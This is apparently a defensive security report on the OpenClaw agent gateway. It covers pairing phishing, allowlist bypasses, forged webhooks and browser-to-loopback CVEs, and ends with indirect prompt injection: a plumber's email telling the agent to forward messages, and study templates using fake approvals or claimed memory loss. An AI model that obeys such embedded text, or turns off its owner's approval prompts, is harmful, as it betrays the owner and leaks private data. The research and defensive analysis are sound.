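Correct permission checks don't help if the owner approves the wrong device. Attackers have exploited this in other products, most visibly in the messaging app Signal, where a user adds a second device by scanning a QR code with a phone. *Google report warns of Russian threat groups targeting Signal Messenger* (SiliconANGLE, 19 February 2025) describes Google's finding that Russian-aligned groups were sending targets malicious QR codes that linked the target's account to the attacker's device.

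According to DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report*, the attackers disguised the codes as group invitations, security alerts and pairing prompts, and used them to read new messages as they arrived. They didn't need to break Signal's encryption, because Signal was delivering the messages to a device the victim had approved. DomainTools also repeats a March 2026 warning from the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA that Russian-linked attackers had compromised thousands of accounts on commercial messaging services. That total is not limited to accounts compromised through linked devices.

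Device-code logins have the same weakness. They are meant for devices without a convenient keyboard, such as a television, which displays a code for the user to enter in a browser on another device. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) describes attackers who posed as a prominent person, befriended the victim and sent an invitation to a Teams meeting. The "meeting ID" was a code that the attackers had requested for their own device. When the victim entered it on the login page, the attackers received a valid access token.

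Help Net Security's *AI-enabled device code phishing campaign exploits OAuth flow for account takeover* describes a later campaign in which attackers got around the usual 15-minute expiry limit by generating codes automatically when they needed them. The campaign affected more than 340 organisations in five countries, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Warns Of New AI-Powered Phishing Campaign That Bypasses MFA* (2026). OpenClaw's limits of five and ten minutes make old codes and requests harmless but give little protection against an attacker who is in live contact with the owner.

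OpenClaw's setup codes work in the opposite direction from Signal's. The gateway issues the code and the new device scans it, so an owner who scans a stranger's code doesn't give the stranger access to the gateway. An attacker would need a code that the owner had created, and might get one by posing as technical support and asking for a screenshot. Even then, the overlay would keep the attacker's device from reaching the port.

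Scanning or pasting a stranger's code can enrol the owner's device on the stranger's gateway. For computers, OpenClaw provides a one-line command with a setup link that includes the gateway's address. If someone pastes an attacker's version, their computer becomes a node of the attacker's gateway, and the default execution policy lets the attacker run commands on it. The attack doesn't involve the victim's own gateway, and the overlay's rules don't block outgoing connections to the internet. Owners should run these commands only if they created the link themselves.

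Ripple's *Manage devices*, written for a system in which several devices jointly sign transactions, tells approvers to confirm by phone or in person that the device's owner started the request. This is good advice for a team's gateway too, provided the approver makes any phone call and uses a number they already had. A person who runs a gateway alone can simply reject any request they didn't start.

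An experimental OpenClaw feature for inviting nodes makes the owner compare a six-digit code before approving a request. The code helps the owner match the request to the right computer when several are waiting. It would not protect an owner who accepts the number from an impostor over the phone.

### Pairing in related products

CoderClaw, an agent product that closely follows OpenClaw's design, has almost the same approval command but with a riskier shortcut. According to CoderClaw's *devices*, if the operator leaves out the request ID, the program approves the most recent pending request. If the operator's phone sends a request and an attacker's device sends another five seconds later, running the command without an ID then approves the attacker's device.

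The same command in OpenClaw only displays the newest request and exits. The operator has to run it again with the exact ID, which gives them a chance to notice an unfamiliar device. CoderClaw users can get the same protection by listing the requests first and always typing the ID.

In ClawCentral, a managed version of OpenClaw, administrators approve or reject node requests with one click, only on an administration page. ClawCentral does not use the Telegram procedure, so the errors in OpenClaw's chat commands matter less there. But an administrator can easily approve a request without reading it, and still has to know which device sent it.

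## Deciding who may message the agent

Neither the overlay nor device pairing stops a stranger from writing to the agent through a chat app. An OpenClaw bot on Telegram uses long polling by default, according to OpenClawBot's *Telegram (Bot API)*, a copy of OpenClaw's own instructions. The gateway connects to Telegram's servers, requests new messages, waits for a response and then repeats the request. Because the gateway opens these connections itself, neither the home router nor the overlay's rules block the responses, so anyone who finds the bot's username can write to the agent.

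Strangers can message OpenClaw even more easily on WhatsApp. According to OpenClaw's *Groups*, there is no separate bot account there, so OpenClaw uses the owner's. Anyone with the owner's phone number can write to it. The gateway has to decide whose messages reach the agent, and it does so separately for direct messages and groups.

### Four policies for direct messages

The owner chooses one of four policies for each messaging channel:

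| Policy | What happens to a direct message from a stranger |
|---|---|
| pairing (the default) | The bot replies with a code, and the gateway does not process the message unless an operator approves the sender |
| allowlist | The gateway drops the message, because the sender's account is not on the owner's list |
| open | The agent receives the message as an instruction |
| disabled | The gateway drops the message, as it does every direct message, including the owner's |

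OpenClaw treats a channel as open only if the list of senders includes a wildcard (an asterisk). If an old configuration says "open" but lists particular accounts, OpenClaw admits only those accounts. OpenClaw's *Telegram access control* warns that, with the wildcard, any Telegram account that finds or guesses the bot's username can command it. That is tolerable only for a deliberately public bot with very few tools.

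For a bot with one owner, OpenClaw recommends an allowlist over pairing. Pairing gives every stranger a reply and a place in the owner's queue of requests, so each stranger is another chance to approve someone by mistake. On WhatsApp, where the bot shares the owner's account, a delivery driver who texts the owner might receive a pairing code. A configuration for one person on Telegram could look like this:

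```json5
{
  commands: { ownerAllowFrom: ["telegram:123456789"] },
  channels: {
    telegram: {
      dmPolicy: "allowlist",
      allowFrom: ["123456789"],
      groupPolicy: "disabled"
    }
  }
}
```

The number stands for the owner's Telegram ID, which the bot includes in its reply to an unknown sender. The owner can start with pairing, copy the ID from that reply and then switch to the allowlist.

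Other agent programs offer similar choices. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code also polls Telegram and uses a pairing code to add the owner's account to an allowlist. Once the owner locks the channel, Claude Code silently drops messages from everyone else. Nous Research's *Security* describes Hermes Agent, which can send strangers a code, ignore them, or politely decline once and then stay silent for 24 hours. Hermes ignores email from strangers by default because inboxes usually contain a lot of unrelated mail.

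Hermes checks a platform's "allow all" switch before any allowlist, so an owner who turned the switch on for a test on Discord and later added an allowlist would still admit everyone. If the owner has configured nothing, Hermes refuses everyone, which is the right default.

### How an operator approves a sender

Suppose the owner has just created a Telegram bot and sends it "hi". The bot replies that access is not configured, then gives the sender's numeric ID, an eight-character code and the exact command for approving the code, as shown in E2B's guide to running OpenClaw in its cloud sandboxes. The owner runs the command on the gateway's machine, and the gateway adds the account to its list of approved senders.

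The owner can also review requests on the control page. Either way, the approver needs admin access, so a phone enrolled with limited access cannot approve requests. Dismissing a request removes it from the queue but does not block the sender, who can ask again.

OpenClaw's *Pairing CLI* explains that approving a code on the command line also makes the approved account the "command owner" if the gateway doesn't have one yet. A command owner can use commands for configuration and for exporting conversations, and can approve dangerous actions by the agent. The control page is safer because it offers this promotion as a separate checkbox, so the operator has to choose it.

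This makes the first few minutes of a new bot the riskiest. If the first code the bot's owner approves on the command line belongs to a stranger, the stranger becomes the command owner. Approving the right account afterwards does not fix this, because later approvals neither replace the command owner nor add another. OpenClaw's `doctor` command warns when a gateway has no command owner, but it would not warn about the wrong one. The bot's owner should set `commands.ownerAllowFrom` by hand before telling anyone the bot's name, or at least check the setting after the first approval.

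OpenClaw stores approved senders in ordinary files in its credentials folder. A program that can write to that folder could presumably add a sender without a pairing code. Hermes blocks its agent's file-editing tools from the equivalent folder, but Nous Research acknowledges that the agent's terminal runs under the same user account and can get around the block.

### Why guessing the code is not the problem

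The codes use capital letters and digits, excluding the easily confused 0, O, 1 and I, which leaves 32 symbols. An eight-character code therefore has 32⁸ = 2⁴⁰ possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each code expires after an hour, and by default each channel can have up to three pending requests.

If an attacker could somehow submit 1,000 guesses a second for the whole hour, they would make 3.6 million guesses. With three valid codes, the chance of hitting any of them would be about 3 × 3.6 million ÷ 1.1 trillion, or roughly 1 in 100,000.

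In practice an attacker has nowhere to submit a guess, because the operator enters the code. The sender receives the code, so an attacker can get a valid one just by messaging the bot. The operator uses the code to identify which request to approve, but it is not evidence of who the sender is.

Some related programs add protection against guessing anyway. Hermes uses codes of the same length and lifetime, and locks approvals for an hour after five failed attempts. IronClaw, another agent program, shortens the lifetime to 15 minutes and limits failed approvals, and its source code includes a comment about reducing the window for brute force. These limits would slow someone who could already run the approval command, but they don't prevent an operator from entering a valid code for the wrong person.

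An attacker can make that mistake more likely. The bot's reply tells the sender to ask the owner for approval, so the attacker has an excuse to send the owner a message such as "It's Anna, your assistant wants you to run this." An owner who shares the bot with relatives or colleagues may be expecting such a request. The owner should contact Anna on a channel they already use with her, ask for the numeric ID in the bot's reply, and compare it with the pending request. An owner who is pairing their own account should approve only the code displayed in their own chat.

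The limit of three requests creates a smaller problem. OpenClaw ignores further requests until one of the three expires or an operator deals with it, so three accounts, each writing to the bot about once an hour, could keep the queue full almost continuously. Nobody seems to have reported such an attack, but a related flaw shows that the queue can block people. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41346* (2026) describes versions in which all of a gateway's accounts on one platform shared a single limit, so requests to one of the owner's bots could stop newcomers from pairing with another. Version 2026.3.31 gave each gateway account its own limit.

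A full queue does not let the attacker in, and people already on the allowlist can still use the bot. But the owner of a new bot would get no code for their own message and would see three requests from strangers, one of which they might approve in a hurry. Adding the owner's numeric ID directly to the allowlist avoids the queue.

### Admitting a second person

By default, all direct messages to an OpenClaw agent join one continuing conversation, so the owner can start on Telegram and carry on in WhatsApp. If the owner approves a second person, that person joins the same conversation and could ask the agent what the owner discussed that morning. Setting `session.dmScope` to "per-channel-peer" gives each sender a separate conversation. OpenClaw's security audit recommends this separation when it detects several people writing to one agent. Even with separate conversations, the agent uses the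 same files and tools for everyone.

The owner can also limit the tools available to one sender. On Telegram, for example, a rule can stop the agent from writing or editing files in one person's chat. A ban in any layer of the configuration takes precedence, so a rule for one chat can't restore a tool the owner has banned for the whole gateway.

### Separate rules for groups

Approval for direct messages should not let someone instruct the agent in a group. OpenClaw puts each group message through its own series of checks:

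1. The group policy is "open", "allowlist" or "disabled". The default is "allowlist", and an empty list blocks every group.
2. Under "allowlist", the group has to be on the list, and a second list can limit which of its members may instruct the agent.
3. The message has to mention the bot, unless the owner has turned this requirement off. Replying to one of the bot's messages counts as a mention, but does not get an unlisted sender past the second check.

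Requiring a mention mostly serves to stop the agent from answering every message. It does not restrict who can use the agent, because any member can type the bot's name.

OpenClaw's developers consider an open policy normal for a private room whose members all trust one another, such as a family chat. There, the membership works as the allowlist, so anyone who can add members can also give people access to the agent. An open policy also needs a list of allowed groups. Without one, the agent accepts any group on Telegram, so a stranger who can add the bot to their own group could give it instructions there.

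The group allowlist controls who can trigger the agent, but not whose text it reads. When an approved member mentions the bot, the model by default also receives quoted messages and recent group history, which may include text from people the owner never approved. The `contextVisibility` setting can remove this text when the sender isn't on the allowlist. OpenClaw treats reports about unfiltered text as suggestions for improvement unless the reporter shows that someone crossed a trust boundary. *Groups* warns that filtering varies between platforms, so an owner should test it on the one they use.

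An owner who wants one agent for both private and group use can run group conversations in a sandbox with only the messaging tools, and keep full access to the machine for their own direct messages. This limits what a group member can do if the owner makes a mistake in one of the lists.

### A quarter of the reported flaws

The adapters that make all these decisions have a poor security record. Suwansathit and colleagues, at Texas A&M University, sorted the 470 OpenClaw advisories from early 2026 into ten categories by the part of the program affected, then mapped those categories to six stages of an attack, from getting in to doing damage. For representative flaws, they compared the code before and after the repair. The advisories arrived in three waves: 73 by 16 February, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 between March and mid-April.

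The message channels account for 119 of the advisories, almost as many as the gateway's own WebSocket connection. An overlay keeps strangers away from the gateway's connection, but anyone on the chat platform can still reach an adapter that checks senders incorrectly.

The study's detailed account of the channels covers only 35 of the 190 advisories in a February snapshot. Thirteen involved ways for senders to bypass an allowlist, ten involved missing or faulty checks on incoming deliveries, and twelve involved leaked credentials or injected text that reached the agent. One of the leaks exposed a Telegram bot's access token in a log, and anyone with that token can impersonate the bot.

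This subset only partly supports the study's explanation that the large channel total comes from one repeated mistake, relying on names that senders can change. Allowlist bypasses make up 13 of the subset's 35 advisories (37%), and the study does not break down the 84 later channel advisories.

### Names that someone else can take

Nextcloud Talk, a chat program that organisations can host themselves, gives every user a permanent ID and a display name. OpenClaw's adapter admitted a sender if either one matched an entry on the allowlist. If the owner listed the user ID "alice", any other user could change their display name to "alice" without special privileges, and the gateway would accept their instructions.

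The fix removed the display name from the comparison. It needed no new security technology, and the developers could have written the code that way from the start. They had tested name matching, but only checked that a sender with a matching name could message the agent.

Telegram has a similar pair of identifiers. Each account has a permanent number and may also have a username, which its holder can change or give up. The adapter accepted either, and ignored capitalization and the "@" sign when comparing usernames. If Alice gave up @alice and a stranger registered it, the stranger gained her access to the agent, and neither Alice nor the owner had reason to notice. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-28480*, an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw as medium severity and lists versions before 2026.2.14 as affected.

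One of OpenClaw's tests used to check that the gateway accepted a group message from a user whose username was on the allowlist. The developers reversed the expected result, so the test now checks that the gateway blocks the message.

Dropping usernames would have locked out anyone whom owners had listed by username, so the developers extended `openclaw doctor --fix` to look up each username and replace it with a number. GCVE's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026), a copy of the advisory in a vulnerability database, describes this conversion as "best-effort" and mentions a new audit warning for entries that aren't numeric.

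The conversion can only find the account that holds the username now. If @alice has already changed hands, the conversion would write a stranger's permanent number into the allowlist. An owner with an old configuration should ask each person for their permanent number and compare it with the converted entry.

Owners can also make the same mistake elsewhere in the configuration. According to *Groups*, the rules that give individual group members extra tools accept usernames and display names as well as IDs. A rule that lets "name:Alice" run commands would presumably apply to any admitted member who adopts that name. The same page lists usernames as valid entries in Telegram's allowlist, but the newer Telegram instructions contradict this.

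According to GitLab, Google Chat's adapter matched senders by email address as well as by permanent ID. Companies sometimes reassign an address after an employee leaves, so the new holder could inherit the former employee's access. Suwansathit and colleagues found the same kind of error in the adapters for Discord, Matrix, Feishu and others. Each adapter's developers had chosen an identifier independently, so the study recommends one shared function that every adapter must use.

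The model is poorly placed to judge who is writing. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers tested live OpenClaw agents for two weeks, and people other than the owners could message the agents. One researcher copied an owner's display name on Discord. The agent refused the impostor in the channel where it had already identified the owner, but accepted them in a new private channel. The adapter should decide who may message the agent, because it has the sender's permanent ID in both channels and can compare it with a list.

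### Approvals and lists that admitted too many

On iMessage, a correctly identified sender could still get too much access. GitLab describes a flaw in which the gateway, when checking the group allowlist, also accepted people whom the owner had approved only for direct messages. A tradesman approved to arrange one appointment could then have instructed the agent in any permitted group he belonged to. OpenClaw has kept the two kinds of approval separate on Telegram since version 2026.2.25. Suwansathit and colleagues count an iMessage advisory among their thirteen cases of changeable names. If they mean this flaw, their category is broader than they describe, because exploiting it did not require anyone to change a name.

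Two other adapters let in too many people because of an empty setting. In the optional Twitch plugin, the list of permitted users had no effect unless the owner had also listed permitted roles, so anyone who could mention the bot could reach the agent. OSV's *CVE-2026-34506* (2026) describes a flaw in the Microsoft Teams plugin before version 2026.3.8 that could let unauthorised senders through if the owner listed permitted channels but left the list of senders empty. An owner who leaves a list blank probably expects it to admit nobody, and should test that with a second account.

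Commands need their own check because an ordinary message and a command such as `/config` can have different permissions. On Slack, an open policy for direct messages also let anyone who could message the bot run privileged commands, even if the owner had restricted those commands to certain people. GitLab's *GHSA-w5ww-7chg-mxcq* (2026), published in July, describes a similar error on Telegram that affected some of the buttons under a bot's messages. The gateway could mark a person who pressed one of these buttons as authorised before checking the list of people allowed to use commands. The study had ended by then, so its totals do not include this flaw.

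### Forged deliveries

Some platforms deliver each new message to a web address called a webhook, which has to accept connections from the platform's servers. If the address is open to the whole internet, anyone can send it a forged message, so the gateway has to verify that each delivery came from the platform. Depending on the platform, it checks either a shared secret sent with the message or a signature computed from the message with a key.

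An allowlist of Telegram's permanent numeric IDs protects the agent only if the gateway checks that messages really came from Telegram. In webhook mode, OpenClaw could run without a secret, and it then accepted any correctly formatted delivery. An attacker who knew the owner's ID could put it in the sender field of a forged message, and the allowlist would let the message through. Owners who kept the default polling mode were safe from this attack because the gateway fetched messages directly from Telegram.

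The optional voice-call plugin, which works with telephone services such as Telnyx and Twilio, had similar problems. It accepted unsigned deliveries from Telnyx if the owner had not configured Telnyx's public key. For Twilio, a compatibility option for the free version of the tunnel service ngrok switched off verification. This let anyone who could reach the address forge a call event, so OpenClaw's instructions understated the problem when they called the option "less secure". A separate flaw let unapproved or anonymous callers reach the agent even when the owner had chosen pairing or an allowlist.

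BlueBubbles, an optional plugin for iMessage, accepted any delivery from loopback, even one with a wrong password. A proxy on the same machine forwards every delivery over loopback, so any overlay member whose device could reach the webhook could have forged a message through Tailscale Serve, and anyone on the internet could have done so through Funnel.

The fixes for Slack, Discord and the other affected platforms made the gateway verify every delivery and removed the exceptions for proxies and loopback. Polling, where the platform offers it, avoids most of this risk and keeps the gateway off the public internet. If a platform supports only webhooks, the owner should expose only the webhook's path through a proxy, set the secret or key before turning the channel on, and send a forged message to confirm the gateway rejects it.

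## When a gateway mistakes an attacker for a trusted client

The BlueBubbles plugin accepted forged messages because they arrived over loopback. In early 2026, researchers reported three similar mistakes in OpenClaw's gateway and its control page. In each case, the software treated a connection from the same machine or the owner's browser as coming from the owner.

| Failure | What the software trusted | What the attacker needed | Fix |
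|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-proxy failure | Any visitor whose connection a proxy on the same machine passed on | A proxy open to the internet, and for direct entry a gateway without a token or password | Patch dated 26 January 2026 |
| CVE-2026-25253 | A gateway address contained in a link | An owner who had logged in to the control page and then opened a malicious link or page | Version 2026.1.29, 30 January |
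| ClawJacked (CVE-2026-32025) | A web page in a browser on the gateway's machine | An owner who opened a malicious page and had a guessable password | Version 2026.2.25, about 26 February |

CVE-2026-25253 and ClawJacked are separate flaws with separate fixes, though some accounts treat them as one because both start with a malicious web page. CVE-2026-25253 leaked a token, however strong it was, while ClawJacked depended on guessing a password. An owner who updated in early February was safe from CVE-2026-25253 but still exposed to ClawJacked.

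### Outside visitors who looked local

A reverse proxy on the gateway's machine accepts a visitor's connection from the internet, then opens its own connection to the gateway over loopback. The gateway receives only the proxy's connection, which comes from 127.0.0.1. Every visitor therefore looks like a program on the owner's computer, unless the gateway also reads the header in which the proxy records the visitor's address.

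Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security-testing company Dvuln, was among the first to draw attention to exposed gateways in January 2026. A blog post with the same title as his article, *Hacking Clawdbot and Eating Lobster Souls* (2026), reports that he found hundreds of control pages on the public internet, and that misconfigured ones exposed API keys, bot tokens and even root access. Far fewer were completely open. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that, of the gateways he had checked by hand, "eight were open with no authentication at all". The rest had varying levels of protection.

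O'Reilly (2026) also wrote the fix, *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy*, which explains that the gateway treated all outside connections as local if the owner ran a proxy without listing it in the `trustedProxies` setting. Outsiders could then bypass authentication and have new devices approved automatically. The patch suggests that a visitor could enter a gateway that had no login, while a visitor to a gateway with a token still needed the token but could then enrol a device without anyone's approval.

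O'Reilly and Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, co-wrote the patch, which made the gateway check for the headers that proxies add. If it found one and the proxy was not on the trusted list, it no longer treated the connection as local. If the gateway also had no login, it refused the connection.

This rule is sound for an unlisted proxy, because a visitor who forges a forwarding header only loses trust. But once the owner lists the proxy, the gateway takes the visitor's address from the header, so a forged header can help an attacker. OSV's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026) describes such a flaw, which arose when proxies appended to the header instead of overwriting it. A visitor could fake a different address to avoid a limit on login attempts, or possibly to pass for a local client. Version 2026.2.21 fixed the flaw.

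According to OpenClaw's *Rate limiting*, the gateway now reads the list of forwarded addresses from right to left, skips loopback and the owner's proxies, and uses the first remaining address. Proxies add addresses on the right, so an address the visitor made up is further left and the gateway never reaches it.

The rule for unlisted proxies is also stricter than in January. The gateway now treats a connection as non-local if it carries any standard forwarding header, and it rejects requests from an unlisted proxy on the same machine before checking the password. The January version only logged a warning if the gateway had a login. An owner who forgets the setting today will notice because the proxy won't work.

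### How a web page reaches a local program

A browser runs code on the user's computer from every site the user visits. The same-origin policy normally limits how one site's code can interact with another site, but it does not apply to WebSocket connections, which the gateway uses. When a site's code opens a WebSocket connection, the browser adds a header naming that site, and the receiving program is responsible for accepting or rejecting the connection.

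depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), an account by the security company that investigated the flaw, reports that OpenClaw's gateway did not check this header. Any web page could therefore open a connection to port 18789 on its visitor's computer. Binding to loopback didn't help, because the browser was already on the machine. Nor did the home router, because the browser made the connection locally. The page still needed a valid credential, and the two browser attacks differ in how they got one.

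OpenClaw's browser-control service, which lets the agent operate a browser, had a related weakness. According to Rapid7, a malicious website could open tabs or change cookies in that browser before version 2026.2.14.

### The link that gave away the token

CVE-2026-25253 was a weakness in OpenClaw's control page. A link to the page could include a gateway address. The page saved that address without checking it, connected immediately and sent the owner's stored token as part of the normal login. If the address belonged to an attacker's server, the attacker received the token.

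If a gateway was on the public internet, the attacker could log in from anywhere with the leaked token. A gateway on loopback could not be reached from outside, so depthfirst's researcher combined the leak with the missing origin check. The malicious page sent the owner's browser to the control page with the attacker's address, collected the token, and then used it to connect to the local gateway from the same browser. OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) confirms that the attack worked on loopback-only gateways and affected anyone who had logged in to the control page.

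The stolen token had admin and approvals scopes. In the demonstration, the researcher used them to turn off the owner's approval prompts for dangerous commands and to make the agent's commands run on the host instead of in a container. He then ran a command on the host. The sandbox worked as designed, since it is meant to contain the agent and anyone with admin access can turn it off.

According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), the fixed version, 2026.1.29, was released on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published the details. The owner must now confirm a new gateway address before the control page connects to it. The update does not cancel a token that has already leaked, so depthfirst advises owners who suspect a leak to replace their token.

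The confirmation prompt fixed the leak but still let web pages connect to the local gateway, and four weeks later another attack used that route.

### A web page that guessed the password

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, describes the attack that became known as ClawJacked. When the owner visits a malicious site, code on the page connects to the gateway on the owner's machine. The code tries passwords until one works, then registers itself as a new device, which the gateway approves automatically. Oasis carried out the whole attack from an unrelated website and was able to converse with the agent, while the user saw no sign of it.

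OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) breaks the attack down into three weaknesses:

- By then the gateway checked the origin of connections from the control page, but not from some other kinds of client. The code on a malicious page could presumably claim to be one of those.
- Wrong passwords from loopback did not count towards any limit.
- Local clients could pair silently, and the gateway extended this to web pages that connected locally.

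buerbaumer and Steinberger, in *feat(gateway): add auth rate-limiting & brute-force protection*, deliberately exempted loopback from the rate limit so that a few mistyped passwords would never lock the owner's command-line tools out of the gateway. They were thinking of programs the owner runs, but a browser on the same machine also runs code written by other people.

The attack worked only if the gateway used a password that an attacker could guess, which is why OSV calls the flaw "serious, but conditional". The documentation of the time describes a setup program that generated a random token by default, so the attack mainly threatened owners who had chosen a password themselves. Oasis's claim that any website could take over an agent this way is too broad, but it is fair for those owners, since a correct guess gave the attacker admin access.

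OpenClaw's developers fixed all three weaknesses within 24 hours of the report. Version 2026.2.25 checks the origin of every direct browser connection, counts wrong passwords from browsers even on loopback, and pairs web pages silently only if they belong to the control page.

### How long guessing takes

Oasis measured "hundreds of password guesses per second" in its tests. At an assumed 300 guesses a second, trying a list of 100,000 common passwords takes just over five and a half minutes (100,000 ÷ 300 ≈ 333 seconds). If the owner's password is on the list, the attacker finds it halfway through on average, in under three minutes, and many people leave a browser tab open that long.

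| Secret | Possible values | Time to try them all at 300 a second |
|---|---|---|
| A password from a list of common ones | 100,000 | 5 minutes 33 seconds |
| Eight random lowercase letters and digits | 2.8 trillion | About 300 years |
| A random 256-bit token | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | About 10⁶⁷ years |

Even a short password would have withstood ClawJacked if a program had picked it at random. Passwords that people choose are vulnerable because people often choose the same ones. OpenClaw suggests the command `openssl rand -hex 32`, which produces a random 256-bit token as 64 characters.

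The gateway now locks out an address for five minutes after ten wrong guesses within a minute. Under this limit, trying the whole list of 100,000 would take about 10,000 lockouts, or 35 days. For browser connections over loopback, the gateway counts wrong guesses from each website separately, so a malicious page can't use up the attempts allowed to the owner's control page. But an attacker with 1,000 subdomains would get 1,000 separate allowances and could, in principle, finish the list in under an hour. The origin check should reject those pages first, so the limit is only a second barrier.

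### The same mistake in later versions

The February fix still skipped the origin check for connections that came through a trusted proxy, which seems to have led to the next flaw. OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026) describes an attack on gateways that leave authentication to an identity-aware proxy. If someone who had logged in to the proxy visited a malicious page, the page could connect through the proxy under that person's identity and request admin access. Since version 2026.3.11, the gateway has checked the origin of every browser connection, with or without a proxy.

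In May, the developers fixed two more flaws that made the gateway wrongly trust local connections. The first let local programs forge a proxy's identity headers. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53832* explains that an owner who ran the proxy on the gateway's machine had to list 127.0.0.1 as a trusted address, but every other program on that machine uses the same address. Since version 2026.5.18, the gateway has rejected identity headers from loopback addresses by default.

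The second flaw, CVE-2026-53817, let an attacker turn temporary access into permanent access. According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, someone who could already reach the control page's pairing process, for example with a shared token on the local network, could pretend to be local and get an admin token for their own device. Replacing the shared token did not remove that device. Version 2026.5.22 fixed the flaw.

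With all of these repairs, the gateway still assumes that a loopback connection is local unless it finds evidence to the contrary, such as a forwarding header or a browser's origin. Connections that arrive by a new route and carry no such evidence get through until someone reports the route. The separate listener for Tailscale Serve is safer because the gateway doesn't have to infer from headers where a connection came from.

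### What the gateway still trusts

OpenClaw still gives local connections privileges beyond automatic pairing approval. A local program that holds the shared token can use some internal functions without a device key, and wrong passwords from local programs never cause a lockout.

The gateway delays its replies when a local program repeatedly sends wrong passwords. OpenClaw concedes that this would not stop a program that opens many connections at once, because the gateway checks each password before delaying the reply. The gateway allows up to 128 unfinished logins at a time from one address, including the loopback address.

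The developers keep these privileges partly for convenience. Some command-line programs run in temporary containers and create a new device key each time, so without silent pairing the owner would have to approve every run. They also justify them by arguing that anyone with an ordinary login on the machine can read the gateway's token anyway. OpenClaw likewise treats anyone who can change the gateway's files as a trusted operator.

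That argument does not cover everything that can open a loopback connection. None of the attackers in the three failures had an account on the machine. They got in through a proxy or browser that the owner was running for other reasons.

Origin checks don't help against local programs either. A browser sets the Origin header to the site that opened the connection, but a program outside the browser can set the header to any origin or omit it.

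The owner can also weaken the checks. A control page at an address other than loopback needs a list of permitted origins, and an asterisk in that list permits every website. Another setting, `dangerouslyAllowHostHeaderOriginFallback`, appears to make the gateway accept any origin that matches the host name in the request. Owners should leave this setting off, because an attacker may be able to control both values through DNS rebinding, in which they point their own domain name at the owner's machine after their page has loaded.

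Plain tunnels remain a gap because they add no forwarding headers. OpenClaw warns owners not to rely on a simple traffic forwarder for secure remote access.

### Whether an overlay would have stopped them

Using an overlay in place of the public proxy would have stopped strangers from exploiting the reverse-proxy failure, because only devices on the overlay could have reached the gateway. Funnel would have given no protection. Serve would have kept strangers out, but it also connects over loopback, as GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026) notes of the BlueBubbles flaw, so before the January patch every overlay member with access to the gateway would probably have looked local too. This would have mattered little on a network that admitted only the owner's phone and laptop, and much more on one with the default policy and several users.

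The overlay would not have prevented the token leak in CVE-2026-25253, because the owner's browser sent the token to the attacker over an ordinary internet connection, which the overlay's rules don't cover. The overlay would have stopped the attacker from using the token from another computer, but the researcher's version of the attack used it from the owner's browser. If the gateway were on a home server and the browser on a laptop, the rule that lets the laptop reach the server would also have let the malicious page's connection through.

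Serve could have made such an attack easier. When the gateway accepts Tailscale logins in place of a token, it identifies the user by the device the connection comes from. A malicious page in the laptop's browser connects from the owner's device, so without an origin check the page might not have needed a token. It would still have had to know the server's name on the overlay, which is harder to guess than the loopback address and default port that most gateways share.

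The ClawJacked attack that Oasis demonstrated took place entirely on one machine, so an overlay network would have made no difference. A random token would have stopped it, as would keeping the gateway on a machine where nobody, including the agent, browses the web. A malicious page that the agent opens in a browser on the gateway's machine has the same access to the gateway as one that the owner opens.

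## What an admitted user, device or message can still do

Suppose the owner of a home server has taken all the precautions described so far. The gateway listens on loopback, the overlay admits only the owner's phone and laptop, and the Telegram allowlist contains one number. The owner asks the agent to summarise the latest email from a plumber. The email contains an invoice, followed by a note saying that the owner has approved a mailbox check and that the assistant should forward the last ten messages to a certain address.

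Whoever wrote the note in that email can reach the model without an overlay login, a device key or a place on the allowlist, because the agent fetched the email for someone who was entitled to ask. If the model follows the note, the gateway receives an ordinary request from the owner's session to send mail, and allows it.

### How a stranger's words reach the model

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one sequence of text. OpenClaw gives the owner's message and the text of an email different labels. These labels help the model distinguish the two, but it can still treat the email's text as an instruction. In *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026) call an attack through such material "indirect prompt injection".

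Injected text often looks like routine office business. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) built a set of attacks on OpenClaw from ten templates. One template puts the attacker's request at the end of an ordinary checklist. Another invents a trail of approvals and tells the agent not to ask again. A third claims the agent has lost part of its memory and should resume an action the user had already authorised.

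Suwansathit and colleagues describe four OpenClaw advisories in which outside text reached the model through a Slack channel's descriptive details, the headers in an error log, the name of a linked resource, and folder names. The developers had treated all four as plain information and had not considered that someone might write an instruction there.

OpenClaw closes reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets around a policy, a login or a sandbox. This is a defensible way to sort bug reports, since no patch to the gateway would make a model immune, but it means owners can't expect a software update to solve the problem.

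### How often the attacks work

Zhao and colleagues ran a real OpenClaw installation on a rented server in spring 2026, with working test accounts for email and chat and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. Their 169 attacks had five aims: to find and send out wallet files, turn off the firewall and automatic updates, run a downloaded script, forward a summary of private email, and transfer cryptocurrency. In the email tests, the user asked the agent to check the five latest emails and reply. An attack counted as a success only if the injected text influenced the agent and the attacker achieved the aim. A language model judged each case, and the researchers also checked evidence such as sent mail and transaction records.

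*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports attacks on agents doing what appears to be legal work, such as sending privileged correspondence and preparing court filings. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) includes 30 attacks on two coding agents through emails, files and web pages. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts to attack 13 models. Contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually can't, but they had to hide the harmful action from the user.

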